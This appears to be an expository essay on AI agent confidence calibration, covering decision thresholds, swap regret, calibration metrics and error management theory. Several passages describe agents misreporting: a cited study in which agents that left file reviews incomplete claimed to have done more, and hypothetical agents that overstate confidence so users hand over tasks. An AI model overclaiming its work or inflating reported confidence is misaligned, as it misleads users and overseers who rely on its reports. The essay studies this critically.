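# When, if ever, miscalibrated confidence helps an AI agent act well

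## What it means for an agent's confidence to be right or wrong

An agent's confidence is the probability it assigns to a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, that an answer is correct, or that a job will get done. The agent is calibrated when those probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, it rains on 60% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. According to decision theory, calibrated beliefs serve an agent best whatever it has to decide. Evolutionary biologists, psychologists and economists have nevertheless argued that overconfidence can help. The disagreement now matters in practice because companies give long tasks to AI systems that can estimate their own chances of success.

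A coding agent, an AI system that edits and tests software with little supervision, might report a 75% chance of success on a certain class of tasks but succeed on only a third of them. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, which gave finished patches a 73% chance of being correct when 35% were. Such an agent may overestimate its skill, or it may have a fair idea of its odds and report a higher number anyway. The error could sometimes be useful, and it doesn't necessarily do harm. When failed attempts have almost no downside, an agent with an accurate estimate would have tried the same tasks.

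### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists had long called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one's own performance is better than it is, as when a student who got three of ten quiz questions right believes she got five. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student guesses that she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing, say, the length of the Nile. People's ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

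Language models show all of these. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% in the favoured answer, against 79% correct, which looks like overestimation. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested for overplacement by having models debate identical copies of themselves, so the right estimate of their chance of winning was 50%. The models' average estimate was 64% at the start and 75% by the closing speeches. When the prompt said their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates started there but still rose to 57%.

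*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested overprecision with questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, where only the order of magnitude counts. The models' 99% confidence ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence and 64% when it was asked for 99%. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are more useful as illustrations of the errors than as measurements of today's systems.

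Moore and Healy would also object to treating the gap between 88 and 79 as pure overestimation. An agent that is too sure it got a particular question right is both overestimating its performance and too certain of its knowledge, and confidence ratings on individual questions cannot separate the two. Having the agent estimate how many questions it got right in the whole set would be a cleaner test of overestimation.

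They also found that people overestimate their own performance on hard tasks yet believe they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks. They attribute this to sensible guessing from limited information rather than vanity. Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is very hard and everyone, including her, scores 1. She has only a vague feeling for how she did, so a sensible guess lies between 5 and what that feeling suggests, perhaps 3. She knows even less about the others, so her guess for them stays nearer 5, perhaps 4. She has overestimated and underplaced herself, even though she reasoned correctly. If everyone scores 9 instead, the same reasoning leads her to guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others.

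Michael and colleagues saw the first half of this pattern in language models. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models put their chance of being right at 34%, but they were right less than 10% of the time. On easier science and reading questions, nearly all the models were underconfident. So anyone who picks out hard tasks after the fact will find overconfidence even in an agent that reasons well. This may explain part of the gap between the coding agent's 75% confidence and its one success in three. But it doesn't excuse the agent if it had the record for that class of tasks and kept reporting 75%.

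Psychologists disagree on whether a person who makes one of the three errors tends to make the others. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) found a stable "core overconfidence" behind all three, but Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found only mixed evidence for a lasting trait.

### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. He lacks discrimination, which is how well an agent's probabilities separate the cases in which it succeeds from those in which it fails (here, wet days from dry ones). The common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure,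 with ties counted as half. Perfect separation scores 1, and the 50% forecaster scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

Calibration has its own measure, the expected calibration error or ECE. Sort the predictions into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that came true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

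ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

All of the coding agent's confidence estimates fall in one bin, so its ECE is 0.75 − 0.33, or about 0.42. Because the formula takes absolute values, an agent that is underconfident by the same amount gets the same score. Michael and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus average accuracy, which keeps the sign. In that figure, however, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another.

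Fixing an agent's calibration does not fix its discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled their GPT agent's estimates after the fact and reduced its ECE to 0.01. But rescaling leaves the cases in the same order, so it could not improve the agent's AUROC of 0.58. The corrected estimates are right on average but give little help in choosing which patch to trust. Cavalan (2026) makes a similar point about people's economic decisions in *The many faces of confidence*, arguing that confidence that does not track ability may do as much damage as overconfidence.

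The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and lower is better. Suppose an agent believes its chance is p and reports q. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent's report q does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when the report equals the belief p. If the agent believes it has a one-third chance of success, its expected penalty is 0.22 for an honest report, 0.40 for a report of 75%, and 0.33 for a report of zero. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.44 for the honest report and only 0.33 for a report of zero, so the agent would do best to report that failure was certain. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reports get the best expected score,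 and some researchers now build such rules into the rewards they use to train models. A proper rule guarantees this only for an agent with nothing at stake except the score.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster for whom these measures part company. On half of all days the forecast is 40%, and it rains on 20% of them; on the other half it is 60%, and it rains on 80%. Set beside the man who always says 50%, the timid forecaster comes out like this, with an umbrella for every forecast of 50% or more:

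| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Umbrella choice right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% of days |
| Timid (40% or 60%) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% of days |
| Timid, recalibrated (20% or 80%) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 80% of days |

Anyone would prefer the miscalibrated forecaster to the calibrated one. Recalibrating the underconfident forecasts improves their Brier score but does not help people stay dry.

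### When the error changes what the agent does

The umbrella decision stays the same because 40% and 20% lie on the same side of the point at which carrying one becomes worthwhile. That point is the decision threshold, and it follows from what is at stake. Let success bring a gain B and failure a loss C, and let doing nothing bring zero. Acting with a probability p of success is then worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, which is above zero exactly when

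p > C / (B + C)

The coding agent believes it has a 75% chance of producing a good patch, but the true chance is one third. If the gain from a good patch is three times the loss from a bad one, the threshold for attempting the task is 25%. Both probabilities exceed it, so the error does no harm. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 80%, and the agent rightly declines the task at either probability. The error leads to a wrong decision when the threshold falls between one third and 75%, which happens when the loss is between half and three times the gain. If the gain and loss both equal B, the agent attempts every task and loses an average of a third of B each time.

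*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives a well-known medical version of the rule. It adds a middle range of probabilities, between those for withholding treatment and those for giving it, in which the doctor should order a test first. This refinement suits AI agents too.

In this calculation, the inflated 75% is at best harmless. The only change it can make is to have the agent attempt something it would otherwise have refused, when the attempt loses on average. A defense of overconfidence has to rely on something the formula leaves out, such as rivals who back down or a belief that itself changes the odds.

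### Held, expressed and acted-on confidence

An agent's confidence may be three separate numbers, though the discussion so far has treated it as one: the belief it holds, the probability it reports (its expressed confidence), and the belief its actions imply. In a person, a gap between belief and report suggests bluffing or modesty, but in a language model it can arise simply because the stated probability is generated text, and nothing guarantees that this text matches what the network has computed about its chances.

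Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict whether a forecasting model's answers would prove correct. Answers that the model stated at 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe's probabilities were closer to the true rates, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated ones. Both separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, so the problem with the stated probabilities was their scale. The probe, however, learned its scale from thousands of graded answers, while the stated probabilities were not fitted in the same way. The result shows that the information is in the network, but it does not establish that the model holds it as a belief.

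Other work finds that a model's stated confidence can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal signal. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated each of four mutually exclusive options, whose probabilities should sum to 100%. The totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the answer was presented as the user's, and from 198% to 315% when it was presented as the model's own. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that stated confidence and confidence computed from the probabilities of the model's words each help predict when a model will abstain (decline to answer), though the two correlate only at about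 0.3 to 0.4.

An observer has to infer the confidence an agent acts on from its choice and the threshold, the chance of success above which acting is worthwhile. An agent that accepts a task with equal gain and loss acts as if its chance of success were above one half. This inference is only as good as the observer's knowledge of the stakes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that if an observer may assume any payoffs, every action becomes rational and implies no belief. An agent that fails often may care little about failing rather than be overconfident.

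Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoided this by stating the stakes. They asked each model sixteen questions about every case, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and described the same stakes in several ways. A model should act the same way whether it is given a threshold of 20%, offered a bet that wins four points or loses one, or told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models' answers changed with the wording, often needing more certainty before the models would "bet". In the strongest models, one inferred number predicted most of the answers, and the plainly stated probability had more than 90% of that predictive power.

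That is good evidence that the three confidences converge as models improve, at least for single decisions. The agreement looks weaker in games and longer tasks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models often fail to choose the action with the highest payoff given their own beliefs, partly because they favour certain answer letters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also traces some failures in simple grid worlds to the step from information to action.

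### Acting well, and for whom

What counts as "acting well" depends on whose gain B and loss C are counted. It could mean getting the most for the agent itself, as measured by whatever its training or its operators reward. It could also mean serving the user, or achieving the largest total for everyone affected, including other agents.

A false report of confidence can raise the agent's payoff while lowering the user's. Suppose the coding agent earns a point for every solved task and loses nothing for a failure. Its threshold for attempting a task is then zero, so it should try everything. The user, however, has to find and undo each bad patch. If a bad patch harms her twice as much as a good one helps her, she should hand over a task only when the agent's chance of success is above two thirds. The true chance here is lower, so she would keep the task if she knew it. If the agent reports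 75%, she hands the task over, which gives the agent a chance at a point but leaves her worse off on average.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review large collections of files and write a one-page brief. In 87 of the 128 reviews that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable models left incomplete, the agent explicitly claimed to have done more than it had. A user who relied on those briefs would have been worse off, whether or not the agents gained anything by overclaiming.

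What benefits a group of agents overall can also benefit the individual agent or the user, or it can benefit neither. If several agents compete for the user's task and all overstate their chances of success, each may be protecting its own share of the work while the task goes to the wrong agent. But an agent that keeps attempting what it will probably fail at, even though this hurts its own results, may find a method that all the others can use.

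## The case for strict calibration

The case for calibration starts with an agent concerned only with its own payoff. The agent knows what is at stake and picks its best response, the action with the highest average payoff if its beliefs about its chances are true. People who favour strict calibration think such an agent should never want to be overconfident or underconfident. A theorem supports them by showing that forecasts are calibrated if and only if no decision-maker who acts on them as if they were true has swap regret, whatever its payoffs. A decision-maker has swap regret if it would have done better by switching to some other action every time it took a particular one.

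Swap regret is how much more an agent could have earned by replacing one of its actions with another every time it took the first. Suppose an agent accepted 600 of a thousand tasks. If it would have earned more by declining all 600, it has swap regret. External regret is a laxer test because it compares the agent's results only with those of taking one fixed action every time, and a miscalibrated agent can pass it. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who announces a 25% chance of rain on every dry day and 75% on every rainy day. Both probabilities are wrong, but acting on them is never worse than taking the same action every day.

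The theorem goes back to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in the 1990s. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), they proved the half that protects calibrated agents, as a step toward a result about games. Hu and Wu also credit the two-way statement to a later survey by Foster and Vohra, *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem*.

### Why the theorem holds

A calibrated agent would have done worse by declining all the tasks it accepted. It may have been 70% confident about some and 90% about others, but its confidence was above its decision threshold each time. Because it is calibrated, 70% of the first group succeeded and 90% of the second. Its overall success rate on accepted tasks is an average of these rates, so it is also above the threshold. By the same reasoning, the agent would have done worse by accepting all the tasks it declined. The argument also works with more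 than two actions, because the probabilities at which a given action is best form an unbroken range, and an average of numbers in a range stays inside it.

To prove the other half, we need to find only one decision-maker whom miscalibration hurts. Suppose that the claims an agent holds 80% likely come true only 50% of the time, and that a decision-maker who believes the agent must name a probability for each claim, with the Brier score as the penalty. They will name 0.8 for these claims. Replacing every 0.8 with 0.5 would have cut their average penalty from 0.34 to 0.25, so they have swap regret. Any gap between a forecast and the true rate produces regret in the same way.

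The strongest argument for strict calibration is that any miscalibrated agent can recalibrate without lowering its average payoff in any decision problem, and will raise it in some. To recalibrate, the agent replaces each of its confidence levels with the rate at which claims made at that level come true, then acts on the new numbers. Underconfident agents gain from this as well as overconfident ones. The timid forecaster in the earlier example was miscalibrated but still more useful than the man who always said 50%, because she knew more. Her recalibrated forecasts would serve everyone at least as well as her timid ones.

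The theorem does not guarantee that a calibrated agent knows much. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that two calibrated forecasters can give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain without either being wrong, because each number is an average over a different set of days. The theorem's guarantee also holds only on average. A model that predicts disease may be calibrated over all patients and still be very inaccurate for those with a rare medical history, so a doctor who can see that history should not accept the model's numbers without question.

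### What an error costs

Suppose an agent believes it has a 0.8 chance of success on a class of tasks where the true chance is 0.5. It gains 1 from a success and loses 2 from a failure, so it should accept a task only if its chance of success is above two thirds. It expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 per task, so it accepts, but it loses 0.5 on average, where declining would have given 0. Conversely, an agent that believes its chance is 0.5 when it is really 0.8 declines these tasks and gives up an average gain of 0.4 each time.

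If a failure reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5 instead of 2, the threshold drops to one third. Both the believed and true probabilities of success are above that, so the same error does no harm. The agent correctly accepts and earns 0.25 per task.

The error still gives the agent a false idea of what it will earn, since it expected 0.7 per task. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two benefits of calibration: "no regrets", meaning that no other way of using the forecasts would have done better, and "no surprises", meaning that the average result is the one the agent expected. An overconfident agent can have no regrets and still be surprised. The surprise matters if the agent or somebody else has already made plans that depend on earning 0.7 per task.

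Whether an error does harm thus depends on the decision. Hu and Wu's Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) measures the worst case. It is the most that recalibrating the forecasts would raise the average payoff in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. Without a limit on payoffs, raising the stakes could make the loss arbitrarily large. For an agent deciding whether to accept a task, the limit means that the choice can change the payoff by at most 1 in any one case.

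The example fits within that limit if we halve the stakes, so that the agent gains 0.5 from a success and loses 1 from a failure. Its overconfidence then loses it an average of 0.25 per task. It would lose more on a task with a higher threshold, as long as the threshold stayed below 0.8. The worst task is one it considers barely worth accepting. If it loses 1 from a failure and gains slightly more than 0.25 from a success, it loses almost 0.375 on average. That figure is its CDL. If the gain were any smaller, the agent would decline the task, and its error would again be harmless.

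CDL and the expected calibration error (ECE) can differ a good deal, though each limits the other:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

Expected calibration error (ECE) counts every error in an agent's confidence, but an error affects a decision only if it moves the confidence across the threshold for acting. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 rain forecasts, spread evenly over 100 levels of confidence, and each level is off by ten percentage points, so its ECE is 0.1. For someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or above, the error can matter only at the twenty or so levels within ten points of 50%. By Hu and Wu's bound, the loss from wrong umbrella decisions is at most about 0.04.

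CDL also shows why errors that are harmless for one decision may not be harmless for others. The timid forecaster's errors leave umbrella carriers no worse off. But a shopkeeper who should bring her stock indoors only when the chance of rain is above 30% would bring it in on every day with a 40% forecast, even though it rains on only 20% of those days.

### Measuring calibration and achieving it

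A good score on some measures of calibration doesn't protect people who act on the forecasts. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, imagine a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Changing each forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point would make them all 50%, which is perfectly calibrated because it rains on half of all days. She is therefore almost perfect by a measure called the distance to calibration. But anyone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or above will have it on every dry day and be without it on every wet one. The researchers' remedy is to add a little random noise to the forecasts, so that differences this small have little effect on decisions. The remaining loss is roughly proportional to √ε, where ε is the original distance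 to calibration.

CDL does protect decision-makers, but it can be impossible to estimate. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, explain why with a perfectly calibrated predictor whose forecasts can be any number between one third and two thirds. No two forecasts are exactly alike, so each has a single outcome. With hindsight, one could replace every forecast with 1 or 0, according to what happened, and the Brier score would improve by at least one ninth. The predictor looks miscalibrated however long the record gets. (An agent that only reports multiples of ten percent avoids this problem, because each number comes up many times.)

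One solution is to compare the forecasts only with corrections that keep them in the same order. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. Their Cutoff Calibration Error measures the largest total bias over any range of forecasts. If it is low, no order-preserving correction would help anyone much. Gopalan and colleagues worked out which other families of corrections allow such a test. They also proved that some standard recalibration methods do nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction, for every proper scoring rule at once. But Rossellini and colleagues found a case in which Platt scaling, a popular method that fits an S-shaped curve to the forecasts, leaves a substantial cutoff error even with unlimited data.

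If an agent's 90% answers are wrong more often than its 70% answers, an order-preserving correction can give both groups the same probability, but it cannot rank the 70% answers above the 90% answers. Bairaktari and colleagues therefore allow all corrections but ask the user to round each forecast to a coarse grid before acting on it. Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), bounds the swap regret of anyone who does so. In their experiments, SCDL still tracked swap regret when the best correction changed the order of the forecasts, but the cutoff error did not.

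| Measure | Who is protected by a low score | Estimation error with T cases |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | Anyone who acts on the forecasts as given | Need not shrink |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | The same, but only against order-preserving corrections | About 1/√T |
| ECE after rounding | Anyone who rounds the forecasts first | About 1/∛T |
| SCDL | Anyone who rounds the forecasts first | About 1/√T |

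The last column leaves out constants and logarithms. With T = 10,000 cases, 1/√T is 1% and 1/∛T is nearly 5%. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, which is also meant to protect decision-makers and be measurable from limited data.

Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster of yes-or-no events can become calibrated in the long run, even against an opponent who chooses the outcomes to spoil its record. The forecaster has to randomize, because an opponent who could predict its forecasts of rain could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Hu and Wu found an algorithm whose expected calibration decision loss (CDL) shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T over T forecasts. No algorithm can match that rate for expected calibration error (ECE).

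Calibration is much harder for events with many possible outcomes. According to 2025 results reviewed in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026), the number of rounds a forecaster needs can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) shows that a guarantee protecting every decision-maker, however many actions it has, would require a breakthrough on expected calibration error (ECE) to improve at a similar rate for all numbers of outcomes. An agent that has to choose among hundreds of diagnoses may therefore be unable to achieve full calibration.

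Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, get around this problem by requiring a weaker form of calibration. They call a predictor decision-calibrated if every decision-maker in a chosen group can correctly work out its average loss from the predictions alone. The amount of data needed becomes manageable if each decision-maker has a limited number of actions. When they recalibrated image classifiers this way, including one for skin lesions, decisions improved. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to a wider range of losses.

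Many tests of AI systems check only confidence calibration, meaning whether the model's top answer is right as often as its confidence implies. Zhao and colleagues proved that this is exactly what a user needs to choose between giving that answer and saying "I don't know", when a wrong answer carries one fixed loss and abstaining carries another. Confidence calibration isn't enough for a doctor who needs to know which of the less likely diagnoses to guard against.

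### One belief for many decisions

Zhao and colleagues argue for calibration mainly because an agent usually uses the same belief for many decisions. If it only ever faced one decision, it wouldn't need to be calibrated, because its belief would only have to fall on the right side of one threshold. But a company may sell one diagnostic model to many hospitals, which offer different treatments and so have different losses. A single hospital's losses also change when a new treatment arrives. The company can't tune the model's errors to suit every hospital, but calibrated probabilities would work for all of them.

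The same is true of an agent whose stakes change. Suppose the overconfident agent from the worked example starts out fixing bugs in a test environment, where a failure loses half as many points as a success earns. Its inflated 0.8 does no harm there, and its operators may never notice the error. They then move the agent to a live system, where a failure loses twice as many points as a success earns, and it begins to lose half a point per task on average. An agent with accurate beliefs would only have to raise its threshold for acting to avoid this loss.

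An agent also bases some beliefs on others, so errors can compound. If a plan has five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan works about a third of the time. An agent that estimates 90% for each step will estimate 59% for the plan. A ten-point error that is harmless when deciding whether to attempt any single step can lead the agent to start a plan it should have rejected.

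Finally, an agent can pass a calibrated belief on to other agents and to the people who oversee it, who each have their own stakes. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) applies this to text written by language models. If readers form calibrated probabilities from the text, they get the same two guarantees as any other user of calibrated forecasts: they can't do better by second-guessing those probabilities, and they know in advance the average loss from their decisions.

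Readers can sometimes correct for miscalibration themselves. Hu and Wu note that someone who has seen enough of the timid forecaster's record will learn that her 40% means 20%. But this requires a record, which goes out of date when a company retrains the model. If the number has passed through several hands, the reader may not know whether somebody has already corrected it. Miscalibration can also lose information. If an agent reports 80% both for tasks with a 40% chance of success and for tasks with a 60% chance, a reader can't tell from the report alone which kind of task it is.

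### What the case takes for granted

The proof is valid, so anyone who thinks miscalibration can help an agent has to reject at least one of its four premises. Each argument for miscalibration depends on one of them being false.

1. The agent can fit its threshold to the stakes. Suppose an agent always needs a chance above 50% before it acts, even when a success brings 1 and a failure costs only 0.5. It will turn down a task with a 40% chance of success, though accepting would earn it 0.1 on average. If it wrongly believed its chance was 60%, it would accept. This is how unequal costs of error could favour a biased belief. Some models of contests also rely on it, because they give the rivals a fixed rule for when to claim a prize.

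2. Others do not react to the agent's confidence. Swap regret compares what the agent did with what it could have done while everyone else's behaviour stayed the same. Foster and Vohra did apply calibration to games, and showed that if two players make calibrated forecasts of each other's moves and best respond to them, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of play in which a trusted umpire could privately tell each player what to do and neither would gain by disobeying. But their players look only at the current round. If a rival would have backed down from a more confident opponent, nothing in the record of its actual moves will show this. The argument that overconfidence can work as a commitment depends on such reactions.

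Calibration does not ensure that the people who act on an agent's forecasts are well informed. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, study a sender who chooses among calibrated predictors to steer the people who rely on them. Suppose a user gains 1 when a task she hands over succeeds and loses 2 when it fails, so she should hand over a task only if the agent's chance of success is above two thirds. The agent has a 90% chance on half the tasks and 50% on the rest. If it reports 70% for all of them, it is calibrated, and she hands over everything, for an average gain of 0.1 per task. If it reported 90% and 50% separately, she would hand over only the first half and average 0.35 across all tasks.

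3. The agent's confidence changes neither its evidence nor its chance of success. The theorem takes the success rate as given, but a confident agent might try harder or stick with a task for longer. It might also attempt things that a more cautious agent would never learn about. The arguments that optimism helps exploration, learning and persistence start here. They don't always require a false belief, however. If believing in an 80% chance raised the true chance to 80%, the belief would be calibrated.

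4. The agent's reward is what we count as acting well. The theorem protects the agent's own payoff and nobody else's. The coding agent that loses nothing for a failure would still leave its user with bad patches to clean up, even if its beliefs were perfectly calibrated. A reward can also depend on expressed confidence directly. If the people grading an agent prefer answers that sound certain, its best response is to overstate its confidence, even if its private estimate is accurate. Overconfidence then pays by the measure used in training, which need not be the user's.

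## The case that unequal costs of error favour biased beliefs

A smoke alarm goes off when somebody burns the toast. Its makers could prevent this by making it less sensitive, but it would then miss some fires, and a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, argue that natural selection has shaped human judgment in the same way. According to their error management theory, when one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, it is better to lean toward the less harmful one, even if this means making more mistakes overall. Some of the theory's defenders conclude that a false belief can serve an agent better than an accurate one. That can be right only if one of the premises behind strict calibration fails, most likely the premise that the agent can adjust its threshold for acting to suit the stakes.

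Haselton and Buss expect people to have evolved a bias toward the less harmful of two possible mistakes when three conditions held: people had to judge under uncertainty, their judgments repeatedly affected survival or reproduction, and one mistake did more harm than the other over evolutionary history.

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, describe an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass, where sticks are nine times as common as snakes. Moving away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, while staying close to a snake can lose the animal 50. It should move if the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or about 2%. So it should move even when sticks are five times as likely as snakes to look like what it sees. If snakes were nearly harmless, it would need strong evidence of a snake to justify moving.

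The title of Haselton and Nettle's paper refers to a person who is fearful about some things and hopeful about others. They expect people to be cautious about outside dangers, where missing a threat can be fatal, and optimistic about what they can achieve by their own efforts, provided that they would lose little by failing compared with what they would gain by succeeding. As evidence, they point out that people think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers. Haselton and Nettle argue that in such cases an overoptimistic belief is better than either an accurate or a pessimistic one.

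### Cautious action without a false belief

The smoke alarm doesn't really support this last claim, because it has no false belief about fire. Its makers set a low threshold for sounding it, and an agent with accurate beliefs can set a low threshold too. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) base their objection on this difference between behaviour and belief. An agent has a behavioural bias if it makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, and a cognitive bias if its beliefs depart systematically from those of a Bayesian, an ideal reasoner who weighs all the available evidence by the rules of probability. Unequal costs alone justify only a behavioural bias.

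Under the earlier threshold rule, an agent needs a chance of success above 50% to act when wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are equally bad, 33% when wrongly holding back is twice as bad, and 9% when it is ten times as bad. The threshold falls fastest when the two errors first become unequal, so a modest difference in how bad they are can change behaviour a great deal.

McKay and Efferson imagine a film star who will approach any woman if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets, and 98% will turn him down. His beliefs are exactly right, though an observer might conclude that he is deluded about his appeal.

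Haselton and Nettle blur this difference by defining adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, an animal that moves away because of a 2% chance of a snake has adopted the belief that there is a snake. The theory then adds little to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, in which an agent picks the action with the best average outcome.

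As noted earlier, an observer who does not know the stakes cannot infer an agent's belief from its actions. McKay and Efferson work this out for an agent that is itself unsure about the stakes. Suppose an AI system checks payments and can flag one as a possible fraud. It believes with probability p that the payment is fraudulent. It also believes with probability q that missing a fraud is z times as bad as raising a false alarm, and otherwise thinks the two mistakes equally bad. Leaving aside the random variation in choices that their model allows, the system should flag the payment when

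p > 1 / (2 + q(z − 1))

Suppose it starts with p = 20%, q = 50% and z = 5. It needs a 25% chance of fraud, so it lets the payment through. A change in any one of the three numbers can make it flag the payment instead:

| What changes | Believed chance of fraud | Chance needed to flag | Flags the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 25% | No |
| It thinks fraud more likely (p = 30%) | 30% | 25% | Yes |
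| It thinks a missed fraud worse (z = 9) | 20% | 17% | Yes |
| It is certain that the costs are unequal (q = 100%) | 20% | 17% | Yes |

Someone who sees only the flag cannot tell which change produced it. Some combinations of changes would also produce it, including ones in which the system assigns fraud a lower probability but treats missing it as much worse.

McKay and Efferson think error management theory can contribute something new, but only if something prevents the agent from having accurate beliefs. They give the example of people who hear an object approaching and tend to expect it sooner than it arrives. Haselton and Nettle explain this bias by arguing that it is safer to be ready too early than too late. But a person with an accurate estimate could also get ready early. If the brain cannot produce accurate estimates and has to err in one direction, however, expecting the object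 too soon is better than too late.

### When a false belief could beat an accurate one

The example of the approaching object compares one error only with the opposite error, so it does not establish that an error can be better than accuracy. An error can be better only if the agent's way of turning beliefs into actions is also flawed. The simplest such flaw is a confidence threshold for acting that stays the same whatever the stakes.

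Suppose this agent is offered a bet with a 30% chance of gaining 4 and a 70% chance of losing 1. The bet is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 on average, and the right threshold for accepting it is a 20% chance of winning. With an accurate belief, the agent declines. If it doubles its estimate to 60%, it accepts and gains 0.5 on average. Overconfidence helps here without influencing a rival or changing the agent's odds.

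The same agent then meets a bad bet, with a 45% chance of gaining 1 and a 55% chance of losing 4. The bet is worth 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 4 = −1.75 on average, and accepting it would be worthwhile only if the chance of winning were above 80%. An accurate agent declines. An agent that doubles its estimate thinks it has a 90% chance, accepts, and loses 1.75 on average. Doubling every estimate therefore beats accuracy only if more than seven in nine of the bets the agent meets are long shots.

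| Agent | Result on the long shot | Result on the bad bet |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, threshold 50% | 0 (declines) | 0 (declines) |
| Doubled belief, threshold 50% | +0.5 | −1.75 |
| Accurate belief, threshold 25% | +0.5 | −1.75 |
| Accurate belief, threshold fitted to the stakes | +0.5 | 0 (declines) |

Halving the threshold has the same effect as doubling the belief. Either change corrects the agent's mistake on long shots but also leads it to accept bad bets. An agent gets both right only if it sets its threshold according to the stakes.

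Haselton and Nettle might reply that evolved biases vary with the kind of decision, so that people overestimate their chances where long shots are common and underestimate them where bad bets are common. Kurzban (2012), in *Mice Managing Mistakes*, doubts that this would be a good design. He imagines a mouse deciding whether to jump a trench to reach some cheese. She could weigh the cheese against the fall, using her best estimate of her chance of getting across. Or she could raise that estimate when the cheese is large, lower it when the trench is deep, and jump if the result is above 50%. To make the same choices the second way, she would need to know the size of the cheese, the harm from a fall and her true chance of success. That is all she needs to make the right decision, so she would have no need to replace a true estimate with a false one.

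The false estimate can also make other decisions worse. Suppose the mouse has lowered her estimate because the cheese is small, and then a cat appears. She now has to compare the jump with other escapes. If her true chance of clearing the trench is 70% but she believes it is 40%, she will prefer a hole that she has only a 50% chance of reaching.

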